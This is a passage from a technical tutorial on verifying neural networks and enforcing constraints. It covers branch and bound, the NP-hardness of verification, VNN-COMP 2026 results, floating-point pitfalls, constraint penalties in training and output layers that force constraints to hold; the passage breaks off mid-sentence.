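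A verifier can split the input range or split on a unit, treating z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 as separate cases. Splitting the inputs works well when there are only a few, as in ACAS Xu. An image has thousands of inputs, so verifiers usually split on units instead. Once they fix the state of every unit, the remaining problem is linear and a solver can settle it exactly. Branch and bound on a ReLU network is therefore complete in exact arithmetic, though it often runs out of time in practice.

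### Why the exact problem is hard

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a "yes" answer can be checked quickly. Given which units are active, one can find the counterexample by solving a linear program. The problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, and no known algorithm for such problems has a worst-case running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

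The second part of the proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the puzzle is to find true and false values for the variables that make every clause true. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the example clause, the unit ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Each clause gets a unit of this kind, and the sum of the units is zero only when every clause is true.

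Inputs such as 0.5 could satisfy this condition even though they represent neither true nor false. To exclude them, the network also computes ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1) for each variable A and sums the results. Each term is zero when A is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The specification is that no input makes both sums zero. Proving or refuting it solves the puzzle, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

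This result describes the worst case, so it does not mean that every network is hard to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the tools tested solved all 100 networks made from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables.

A proof can also be far longer than a counterexample, because it may have to account for an enormous number of regions.

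### From Reluplex to two minutes

Verifiers have become much faster at checking the ACAS Xu networks. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, one of the first verifiers to handle networks of that size, by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. Reluplex temporarily allows violations of the ReLU constraints, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only when the repairs keep failing. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the 45 networks, and the original checks took from seconds to days, though some never finished.

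The competition still uses these properties. It checks four of them on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, for a total of 186 problems, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. In 2026, three tools solved all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. One of them, PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 46 problems. Part of this gain comes from better hardware, since the leading tools run on graphics processors (GPUs).

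The results of SuperSimple show the value of splitting a problem. This deliberately basic tool searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

### The 2026 competition

Each VNN-COMP problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The organisers themselves run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The main track had 3,373 problems, grouped into 24 benchmarks.

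| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Settled | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 (94%) | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 (92%) | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 (79%) | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 (78%) | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 (46%) | 14 |

The last column also includes cases in which a tool reported a counterexample but supplied none. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation, whose α values it improves step by step, with branch and bound on a GPU. It also won the previous year, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck is a new tool that developers at Stony Brook University created in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

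These percentages don't estimate how likely a verifier is to settle a new problem. Nearly a third of the problems come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and developers could adjust their tools to each one. Some benchmarks are harder than the problems found in ordinary use, because their proposers removed any that simple bounds could solve.

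The safeNLP problems also show how much a verification result depends on the specification. The networks in these problems classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the specification covers a box that contains one sentence and several rewordings of it. The two leading tools settled all 1,080 problems and found counterexamples in 662. However, a counterexample is only a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence.

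Collins Aerospace contributed a benchmark closer to engineering practice, with networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. The 62 properties include robustness, monotonicity around given inputs, and limits on the estimate when the inputs lie in certain ranges. Seven tools settled all of them.

### The size of the networks

Whether a verifier can handle a network depends less on the number of weights than on how many inputs can vary, how much they can vary, and how many units have an uncertain state.

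| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators (cGAN) | up to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 (a disputable claim of 200 is discussed below) |

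VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the competition, but its specifications restrict which pixels may change. They range from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values, one for each colour of each pixel. Ladner and colleagues don't give the size of the changes, so the 18 proofs cannot be compared with robustness results at a standard radius. The image generators are large too, but only five numbers control each image.

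Nobody proved any property of the traffic sign networks, which use a sign function that jumps between −1 and 1 instead of a ReLU. Training a network so that its properties are easy to prove allows tighter bounds, but this approach changes the network as well as the verifier.

Memory also limits the size of network that can be verified. Standard bound propagation has to fit all the weights and relaxation coefficients on one GPU, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. They divide this data among several GPUs with techniques that developers already use to train large models. This allows larger networks to fit in memory, but it does not reduce the number of cases that branch and bound may have to examine.

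Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to bound than ordinary ReLU networks because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and because they use functions that are not piecewise linear. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with a simpler one. They classify small images with about 60% accuracy. At ε = 1/255, which allows each colour value to change by up to one step out of 255, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 123 of 200 images within the limit of 100 seconds per image.

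Researchers have started to apply similar methods to GPT-type language models. In September 2026 the NeuralSAT team proposed ZonoGPT for verifying large GPT models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million weights. The method checks whether the most likely next token (piece of text) stays the same when the numbers representing the input text change slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, it certified 20 of 50 samples.

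Those certificates are not proofs, because the method relies on a safety factor supported by tests but not guaranteed by a theorem. A factor of 1.5 gave a higher rate, 54%, but also some wrong certificates. A factor of 2 gave no wrong certificates in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. The certificates also cover only small numerical changes, not different wordings.

For much larger language models, *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) finds that existing guarantees cover a protective layer around the model, a distribution of prompts, a set of tests or a record of the model's actions, rather than the model's worst case.

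### Wrong proofs

Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer. Agate, a new tool, gave 955, most of them because of a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, including 86 in safeNLP. α,β-CROWN gave one, in SoundnessBench, a benchmark that α,β-CROWN's own team had designed to expose such errors by hiding counterexamples where ordinary searches rarely find them.

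The competition can miss false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the correct answer, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must provide a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false proof earns full points. SobolBox, for instance, samples a network's outputs and reports a proof if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer describes these proofs as "high-confidence but unsound", yet the tool received credit for 204 of them.

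The vision transformer benchmark has the same weakness. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 images, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" might also have scored 200. ACT gave ten wrong answers in other benchmarks. Its result here may be correct, but the competition provided no way to confirm it.

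Rounding makes some disputes harder to settle. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct. In the repaired vehicle network, for example, the speed at x = 0 equals the limit exactly, so the requirement holds with no margin. If the judges allow an error of 0.0001 in the output, x = 0 passes as a counterexample even though the property is true.

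In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to meet the input condition exactly. They still accepted counterexamples with output errors of up to 0.0001 without penalising the tool, but no longer let them overturn another tool's proof.

### Exact arithmetic and real computers

A correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one that runs in the product. Most proofs treat weights and outputs as exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a limited number of digits. The order of additions can then change the result. In the standard 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, whereas 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order may depend on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once.

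Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that a verifier can be sound for a network computed in exact arithmetic and still give false guarantees about the deployed network. They tested eight verifiers on deliberately manipulated networks, and all eight failed to detect harmful behaviour that could appear in deployment. More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve this problem, because the deployed network still rounds. They offer no general solution, but they show that interval bounds cover the deployed network's output if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the deployed code. This requires a system in which the order of operations never varies.

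The danger is much smaller when nobody has tampered with the network. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for false certificates in three ordinary image classifiers. The certifier uses the margin m, the gap between the scores of the top class and a competing class, and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input. It certifies an image against input changes of size up to ε if m > L·ε for every competing class.

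Murray found false certificates in 32-bit arithmetic, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. His search found none at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, measured as straight-line distances between images. False certificates appeared at radii of 0.0004 to 0.009 with 16-bit arithmetic, which saves memory but rounds more coarsely.

Someone who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray altered the three classifiers in ways that lowered their accuracy by less than two percentage points, then found false certificates at the standard radii for 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified test images. These figures are minimums because his search could have missed some false certificates. A proof in exact arithmetic is therefore not enough for a network from an untrusted supplier.

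### Checkable proofs and bounds that include rounding

A verifier needs less trust if it produces a proof certificate, a record that a separate and much simpler program can check. For the repaired network, the table of four ranges is nearly a certificate. The checker must confirm that the ranges cover everything from 0 to 1, that each formula follows from the weights, and that E is not positive at either end of any range. It doesn't have to search for the right cuts, because the verifier has already found them.

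Several groups, including the NeuralSAT team, have published methods for producing such proofs. The competition does not yet require them, although Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal. One drawback is that certificates can be large, since they may need an entry for every region that branch and bound created. Checking a certificate also does not solve the floating-point problem if the certificate describes the network as computed in exact arithmetic.

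Murray's own certifier addresses that problem by adding a bound on rounding errors to the test. Roughly, it requires m > L·ε + d, where d covers rounding at the original image and at every image within ε of it. The stricter test certifies fewer images, but the drop was small for all of his models except those for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Measuring a model's behaviour in higher precision before deployment reduced d and recovered most of that drop.

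Each check takes milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The current certifier handles only networks made of fully connected layers with ReLU units. Murray confirmed the underlying theory with Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the Python program that issues the certificates is unverified, so a bug in it could still produce a false certificate.

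## Adding the requirement to the training loss

A verifier can show that a finished network is faulty, but it doesn't repair the fault. Developers can try to prevent the fault by adding the requirement to the loss that training lowers:

total loss = task error + λ × violation.

The task error is the ordinary loss. The violation is zero when the network meets the requirement and grows the further the network is from meeting it. The weight λ sets how much a violation counts relative to the task error. For the small vehicle network, the violation at distance x is max(0, N(x) − x), which is the excess speed, or zero if there is none. The task error has to stay in the training loss because a network that always outputs zero has no violations.

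The requirement covers infinitely many inputs, so developers must choose how to measure the violation. They can measure it at sampled inputs or at the worst input that a search finds, or they can compute an upper bound on it over a whole region.

### Sampled inputs

Suppose developers measure the violation of the faulty vehicle network at 21 distances, spaced 0.05 apart, and all of them miss the faulty strip. The penalty and its gradient are then zero, so the penalty does not change the weights, however large λ is. The spike remains unless reducing the task error happens to remove it.

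Drawing new random distances at every training step would work better here, since about 2% of them would land in the strip. But with thousands of inputs, a faulty region can be so small that random points practically never land in it.

### Turning a logical rule into a number

The speed limit is already an inequality between numbers, but a rule such as "if A then B" is either true or false, so it has no useful gradient. Fuzzy logic gives the rule a degree of truth between 0 and 1, but it has several formulas for "if … then", and training behaves differently with each. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) compares these formulas using the rule "if it is a raven, it is black".

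Let a be the network's confidence that an object is a raven, and c its confidence that the object is black. The Reichenbach formula gives the rule "all ravens are black" a truth value of 1 − a + ac for that object. The Gödel formula gives 1 if a ≤ c, and c otherwise. Both agree with ordinary logic when a and c are 0 or 1. Training raises this value, and the formula's derivatives determine whether it does so by raising c or lowering a.

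| | Reichenbach | Gödel |
|---|---|---|
| Truth at a = 0.6, c = 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Push to raise "black" | 0.6 | 1 |
| Push to lower "raven" | 0.5 | 0 |
| Truth at a = 0.1, c = 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Push to raise "black" | 0.1 | 1 |
| Push to lower "raven" | 1 | 0 |

In the lower half of the table, the object is probably neither a raven nor black. The Reichenbach formula mainly lowers the confidence in "raven", which is sensible. The Gödel formula raises the confidence in "black" at full strength and never lowers the confidence in "raven".

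The choice of formula affects accuracy. Van Krieken and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with labels for only 1% of the images, and added true rules such as "if two images both show a zero, they show the same digit". Accuracy was 95.0% without the rules, 96.9% with the Reichenbach formula and 90.6% with the Gödel formula. With the Gödel formula, only 7% of the gradient on the "then" parts of the rules, measured by size, pushed towards a true statement.

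The Reichenbach formula has a weakness too. Training can move the network's outputs from 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black" to 0.3 and 1. The rule is then completely true, but the network has largely stopped recognising the raven.

Logic Tensor Networks apply fuzzy logic to a whole set of rules. A neural network computes the degree of truth of each basic statement, such as "this is a raven", and fuzzy operators combine these values. Training raises the truth of all the rules together. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022), a survey, calls the underlying language real logic. To score a rule about "every object", the method combines the rule's truth values over the available examples. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that the logic is no longer sound when this score comes from a sample.

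### DL2 and semantic loss

*DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019) starts from comparisons between numbers instead of degrees of truth. The comparison t ≤ t′ has the penalty max(0, t − t′), "and" adds the penalties of its parts, and "or" multiplies them. The total is zero exactly when the rule holds. For the speed limit, this gives the penalty used above.

In ACAS Xu, the rule "do not advise clear of conflict" means that at least one of the other four advisories must have a higher score. DL2 turns this into a product of four shortfalls, one for each of those advisories, which is zero if any shortfall is zero. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) explains that DL2 has no separate formula for "if A then B" and treats it as "not A, or B".

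DL2 adds the losses of conditions joined by "and", which avoids a problem with Probabilistic Soft Logic, an older method. For the rule that two outputs both equal 1, the older method uses max(0, x₀ + x₁ − 1). When both outputs are 0.2, the gradient of this formula is zero, so training cannot correct the outputs even though they break the rule. DL2 uses |x₀ − 1| + |x₁ − 1|, which pushes both outputs upwards.

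Semantic loss treats the outputs as independent probabilities, calculates the probability that the rule holds, and uses the negative logarithm of that probability as the penalty. With a = 0.6 and c = 0.5, the probability of a raven that is not black is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.7, and the penalty is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. Logically equivalent versions of a rule get the same penalty, whereas fuzzy logic based on multiplication gives "A and A" a truth of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 when A has a truth of 0.6.

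The drawback is the amount of calculation. A rule about 30 yes-or-no outputs can involve more than a billion combinations. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024) found semantic loss intractable on three of its four tasks.

Fischer and colleagues tested DL2 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They required the network to give each group of related classes, such as people, a total probability close to 0 or 1, and applied the penalty to unlabelled images. The share of test images that broke this rule fell from 25.2% to 9.1%, and accuracy rose from 45.2% to 47.4%.

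In another experiment, a network learned without labels to predict the shortest distance from one point of a graph to every other point. Its training loss contained only the conditions that such distances must meet. The network's mean squared error was 0.103, compared with 0.090 for a network trained on the correct answers.

### Physical laws as penalties

A physics-informed loss penalises outputs that violate a known equation. Chiatti and colleagues include such equations among the expert knowledge that can guide learning. Suppose a network predicts the speed v of a coasting vehicle at time t, and the vehicle slows according to v′ = −0.5v, where v′ is the rate of change of speed. The penalty at each sampled time is the square of the residual, v′ + 0.5v. If the network gives v = 4 and v′ = −1.5, the residual is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.25. Software computes v′ by differentiating the network's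 output with respect to t.

The sampled times leave gaps, just as the sampled distances do. Even if the residual is small at every time, the predictions may be inaccurate. If the starting speed is correct and the residual never exceeds 0.01, the speed error for the coasting vehicle stays below 0.02. For a quantity that grows according to v′ = 0.5v, the same residual can lead to an error of 2.9 by time 10, because the equation amplifies early errors. Designers can instead build some laws, such as the conservation of energy, into the architecture.

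### Searching for the worst input

Adversarial training looks for violations between the sampled inputs. Each training step searches the region around an example for the input with the highest loss, then changes the weights to lower the loss there. The usual search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), follows the gradient as in adversarial testing, but if the input leaves the region, PGD moves it back to the nearest point inside.

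In the faulty vehicle network, a search that starts at 0.55 and moves in steps of 0.01 reaches the spike at 0.52 after three steps. The penalty there is 0.096. At 0.52, only the first of the three weights (10, −20 and 10) affects the speed, and lowering it to 5.2 is enough to remove the violation. The repaired network, with weights 4, −8 and 4, receives no penalty because it has no violation. As in testing, however, a search that starts below 0.50 misses the fault.

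In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) combined this kind of search with logical penalties. One test case was a controller with six inputs that must keep a small gliding drone on a straight path. Training on ACAS Xu would have required private data. They checked each rule at random inputs and at inputs chosen by an attack.

| Rule for the controller | Ordinary training, attacked inputs | DL2, random inputs | DL2, attacked inputs |
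|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch down when far above the path | 34% | 100% | 98% |
| Give an intermediate output when near the path at a suitable angle | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Pitch up when just above the path, fast and pitching down quickly | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Limit how fast the output changes near the path | 0% | 100% | 72% |

Random testing would have found no fault in any of the four DL2 controllers, yet the attack found violations of the last rule in 28% of cases. All the percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests a small test set, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The controllers' typical error also rose from about 3% of the output's range to between 6% and 15%, depending on the rule.

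Networks still often break some rules after this kind of training. Fischer and colleagues required a classifier's output for a blend of two images to match the same blend of its outputs for the separate images. Training with DL2 raised compliance only from 18% to 42% on handwritten digits and from 21% to 53% on pictures of clothing. Each pass through the training data took about ten times as long with rules that needed a search, and about twice as long with rules applied only to the training examples.

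*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) describes two further drawbacks of adversarial training. A stronger or different attack may still succeed, and the trained networks usually remain too hard to verify in a reasonable time.

### Bounding a whole region

Interval-bound training penalises an upper bound on the violation instead of the violation at a point. It computes this bound by passing intervals through the network, as a verifier does. The calculation uses ordinary operations such as matrix multiplication, so the bound has a gradient and training can lower it, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains.

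For the faulty vehicle network, the four terms of the excess speed over the cell [0.50, 0.55] have upper bounds of −0.10, 0.50, 0 and 0.10, which add up to a bound of 0.5. Training can therefore lower this bound, and once it reaches zero, no spike can remain in the cell. This doesn't depend on a lucky sample or starting point.

The same calculation for the repaired network gives −0.10 + 0.20 + 0 + 0.04 = 0.14, although that network already meets the requirement.

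| Penalty for the cell [0.50, 0.55] | Faulty network | Repaired network |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled at the two ends | 0 | 0 |
| At the worst point found by a search | 0.096, or 0 if the search misses the spike | 0 |
| Interval bound | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| True worst violation | 0.096 | 0 |

This penalty on a correct network causes much of the accuracy loss in interval-bound training. Suppose the three weights are k, −2k and k, so that k sets the height of the bump. The requirement holds for every k up to 5.2, but the interval bounds for all 20 cells fall to zero only when k is at most 1.1. The cell [0.55, 0.60] sets the strictest limit, although the bump does not reach it. If fitting the training examples requires k = 4, training that removes the whole penalty must flatten the bump to about a quarter of that height. The speed at 0.52 then falls from 0.496 to 0.438, although the requirement allows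 a speed of up to 0.52 there.

Smaller cells allow a higher k. With cells 0.01 wide, k can reach about 3.5, but training must calculate 100 bounds instead of 20. The tutorial on α,β-CROWN applies the same idea to controllers and splits a region further when training cannot bring its bound to the required level. For a quadrotor, the resulting network was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

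### Mixing attacks and bounds

For a classifier, interval-bound training computes a lower bound on the gap between the correct label's score and each other score, then calculates the loss as if every gap were at its lower bound. De Palma and colleagues explain that the true worst-case loss lies between the adversarial loss, which may be too low, and the interval loss, which may be too high. MTL-IBP, one of the methods they tested, mixes the two:

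loss = (1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × interval loss.

Applied to the penalties in the table with α = 0.1, this mixture gives 0.136 for the faulty network and 0.014 for the repaired one, a tenth of its former penalty. If the search misses the spike, the faulty network still receives a penalty of 0.05.

A related method, SABR, applies interval bounds to a small box around the input that the attack found, instead of to the whole region. Another, CROWN-IBP, starts with bounds based partly on linear relaxation and can shift to pure intervals during training. De Palma and colleagues note that tighter bounds often make the loss harder to minimise. Many methods enlarge the region gradually, from a single point to the full radius ε, to keep training stable.

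In experiments with CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found that accuracy on unaltered images fell steadily as α rose. The best α was about 0.5 when each colour value could change by 8/255, but between 0.001 and 0.01 when it could change by 2/255. They also found that a loss closer to the true worst case did not necessarily produce a better network. The aim of training is therefore an accurate network that a verifier can handle, rather than a precise estimate of the worst case.

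### A low loss is not a proof

*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) calls a loss "sound" if a low value guarantees that the network meets the specification, and "complete" if every network that meets the specification has a low loss. In the vehicle example, the sampled penalty is not sound, because it is zero for the faulty network, and the interval penalty is not complete, because it is positive for the repaired one.

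None of the three methods guarantees that the finished network meets its requirement. Sampling and searching can miss a violation. Interval bounds don't miss any, but training lowers the average bound and may stop while the bound for some region is still positive. Training also usually covers only part of the input space. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the penalty applies within distance ε of each training example. Developers therefore still have to run a verifier on the final weights, as De Palma and colleagues did with branch and bound.

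Sometimes the loss calculation can also prove that the network meets the requirement. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a network as a certificate that a controller will reach its target and avoid unsafe states with at least a chosen probability. The method divides the whole state space into cells and bounds the violation in each one. If the total loss reaches zero, the certificate is valid, but training may not reach zero.

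### Changing a requirement and choosing λ

Developers can change a soft constraint easily. To lower the speed limit from x to 0.9x, they edit one term of the loss and retrain, without redesigning the network. But retraining a large network can take a lot of computation, and any proof about the old weights doesn't apply to the new ones. Some requirements are also hard to express in the available tools. The tool built by Flinkow and colleagues needs a fixed lower and upper limit for each input, so it cannot exactly represent a condition such as "the drone is above the line y = −x".

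The choice of λ is harder. Suppose the training data contain one bad example that gives a speed of 0.616 at a distance of 0.52, and the network can choose its speed s at that distance freely. With a squared task error, training minimises

(s − 0.616)² + λ·max(0, s − 0.52).

If λ is 0.1, the best speed is 0.566, which still breaks the limit. The violation disappears only when λ is at least 0.192. If developers square the penalty, the remaining violation is 0.096/(1 + λ), which shrinks as λ grows but never reaches zero.

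A very large λ can make training neglect the task. The effect of such weights can also be hard to predict: De Palma and colleagues found that some measures of robustness first rose and then fell as the weight α increased. Flinkow and colleagues used GradNorm, an algorithm that adjusts the balance between the two parts of the loss during training. This saves developers some tuning, but the trained network may still violate the requirement.

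Each added rule brings another weight to choose, and the rules may contradict each other. Suppose a second rule requires the vehicle to travel at 0.1 or faster, so that it does not block traffic. At a distance of 0.04, no speed satisfies both rules. With simple penalties, the best speed satisfies the rule with the larger weight, but with squared penalties of equal weight it is 0.07, which breaks both rules. In either case, training ends with a positive loss, which doesn't reveal the contradiction because it could equally mean that λ is too small, the network is too simple or training stopped too early. Developers can check for contradictions before training by using a logic solver to determine whether every permitted input has an output that satisfies all the rules.

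## Output layers that force numerical constraints to hold

A network trained with a penalty may still break its requirement. Developers can rule this out by adding a layer that checks the network's raw output and, if the value is not allowed, replaces it with one that is. For the small vehicle network, the layer computes

min(N(x), x) = N(x) − ReLU(N(x) − x).

At a distance of 0.52 the raw speed is 0.616, so the layer subtracts the excess of 0.096 and the vehicle travels at 0.52. At a distance of 0.60 the raw speed of 0.48 is within the limit, so the layer leaves it unchanged. The layer always outputs the smaller of the raw speed and the limit, so the limit holds for every x and every setting of the weights, and there is no need to run a verifier on N to check it.

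Developers usually keep the layer in place during both training and use. The loss then measures the error of the corrected output, and training adjusts the weights to make that output accurate.

### Moving to the nearest allowed value

A network with several outputs can usually reach the allowed set in many ways. Orthogonal projection chooses the nearest allowed point:

y = argmin over z in C(x) of ‖z − y_raw‖².

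Here C(x) is the set of allowed outputs for input x, and argmin means the z that makes the squared distance smallest. The set can change with the input, as the speed limit does.

For a single linear constraint a(x)·y ≤ b(x), the nearest point has a simple formula:

y = y_raw − a · ReLU(a·y_raw − b) / ‖a‖².

*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives an example with two outputs, where the first must be at least x times the second. Written as a·y ≤ b, this constraint has a = (−1, x) and b = 0. Suppose that x = 1 and the raw output is (3, 5). Then a·y_raw and ‖a‖² are both 2, so the layer subtracts (−1, 1) and returns (4, 4), which meets the constraint exactly.

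With more than one constraint, the nearest point generally has no formula, so the computer must solve a small optimisation problem for every prediction, and for every example at every training step. Most of the methods below try to avoid this work or speed it up.

ConstraintNet, an early design from 2020, needs no correction step when the corners of the allowed set are known. The network produces positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the corners, which always lies inside the set. If a vehicle's speed must lie between 0 and x, the corners are 0 and x, and the network only sets the fraction of x. However, the number of corners can grow quickly. Ten outputs, each with a lower and an upper limit, give 1,024 corners.

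### Several linear constraints at once

HardNet handles several linear constraints, written together as A(x)y ≤ b(x), with one formula:

y = y_raw − A⁺ ReLU(A·y_raw − b), where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

Each row of A holds one constraint. Multiplying both sides by A gives Ay = min(A·y_raw, b), so the layer applies the vehicle's min rule to every constraint separately. A similar term enforces lower limits, and setting the two limits equal gives an equality constraint.

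HardNet's output always satisfies the constraints, but it isn't always the nearest point to the raw output that does. Suppose the constraints are y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, and the raw output is (0, 3). The nearest allowed point is (−1, 2), but HardNet returns (0, 1) because it leaves y₁ unchanged when y₁ ≤ 1 is already satisfied.

The formula works only if A has full row rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. A therefore can't have more rows than the network has outputs, although each row can carry both a lower and an upper limit. The vehicle network has only one output, so adding a second upper limit, such as a fixed maximum speed of 0.55, gives A two identical rows and leaves AAᵀ without an inverse. A more general form of A⁺ always exists, but it would average the two corrections. At a distance of 0.52, it would subtract 0.081 from the raw speed and return 0.535,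 which breaks the distance limit. Developers could use the smaller of the two limits here, but constraints on several outputs often don't combine so easily.

*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee et al., 2026) removes the rank condition by trying combinations of constraints. For each combination, its layer computes a candidate output that lies exactly on those limits, if possible. The layer discards any candidate that breaks a constraint and returns whichever remaining candidate is nearest to the raw output. In the example with two speed limits, the candidates are 0.52 and 0.55. The second breaks the distance limit, so the layer returns 0.52. If a limit contains more than one point, as an edge or a surface does, a second trained network can influence which point the layer uses.

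There are up to 2^m − 1 combinations of m constraints, which is 7 for three constraints and over a million for twenty. The layer never needs to combine more constraints than there are outputs, which often reduces the number. A "Lite" version tries only single constraints and the largest combinations, which cuts the count from 1,023 to 473 for a problem with 5 outputs and 11 constraints.

CAffNet's output can also jump when two candidates are equally near, which may matter if the output controls a machine.

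### Repeated corrections

Many constraints are nonlinear. A robot that must stay outside a round obstacle has a curved boundary it cannot cross, and nonlinear equations relate the voltages and power flows in an electrical grid. Several methods move the network's output toward the allowed set in small steps instead of using one formula.

*DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) handles the equality constraints first. If there are 100 outputs and 50 equations, the network predicts 50 of the values and the layer solves the equations for the rest. The layer then takes gradient steps to reduce any violation of the inequalities while keeping the equations satisfied. In the paper's experiments, it took 5 or 10 steps per prediction. For linear constraints the steps are certain to converge, but the layer stops after a fixed number of them, so a small violation may remain. FSNet, a 2025 method, also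 reduces the violation step by step. According to Zhao and colleagues, whether it satisfies the constraints exactly depends on the number of steps and the tolerance.

*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) computes the orthogonal projection itself for convex constraints. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a box or a ball but not in the space around an obstacle. Πnet describes the allowed set as the overlap of two simpler sets, such as the solutions of some linear equations and a box, and projects onto each in turn. After a finite number of rounds, the equations hold, but the inequalities may hold only approximately. More rounds bring the result as close as desired to the true projection. During training, Πnet calculates the gradient from the conditions that the final answer satisfies, so it doesn't have to store every round.

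*HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles nonlinear equalities and inequalities together. At each step it replaces the constraints with straight-line approximations and applies a version of the HardNet correction, damped by a small number ε. The damping prevents the method from getting stuck where the original correction would, but it also means that each step leaves part of the violation in place. In the vehicle network with ε = 0.3, each step removes about 77% of the excess speed, which falls from 0.096 to 0.022, then to 0.005, and is about 0.00000004 after ten steps. For general constraints, the violation shrinks towards zero only if their shape meets certain conditions. The paper's experiment used 500 steps.

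Whichever method developers use, they can easily measure how much a given output still violates the constraints. A system can therefore reject an output that is too far from the allowed set, provided it has a fallback available.

### Why gradients vanish at the boundary

Suppose the correct speed at a distance of 0.52 is 0.45, but the network's raw speed is 0.616. The layer returns 0.52, so the error is 0.07. Training should lower the raw speed, but lowering it slightly, to 0.61, still gives 0.52 after correction. The gradient is therefore zero, and this example does nothing to improve the network. Training may still fix the error if other examples move the weights in the right direction.

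With several outputs, only part of the gradient disappears. In Min and Azizan's example, the raw outputs (3, 5) and (2, 6) both become (4, 4), so training gets no gradient along the line between them, but it still gets one along the boundary of the allowed set.

Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, avoid this by mapping every raw output to a different point inside the allowed set. They choose a fixed point u₀ inside the set, called the anchor, and draw a line from it towards the raw output. If the raw output is allowed, q is the raw output itself. Otherwise q is the point where the line leaves the set. The layer returns

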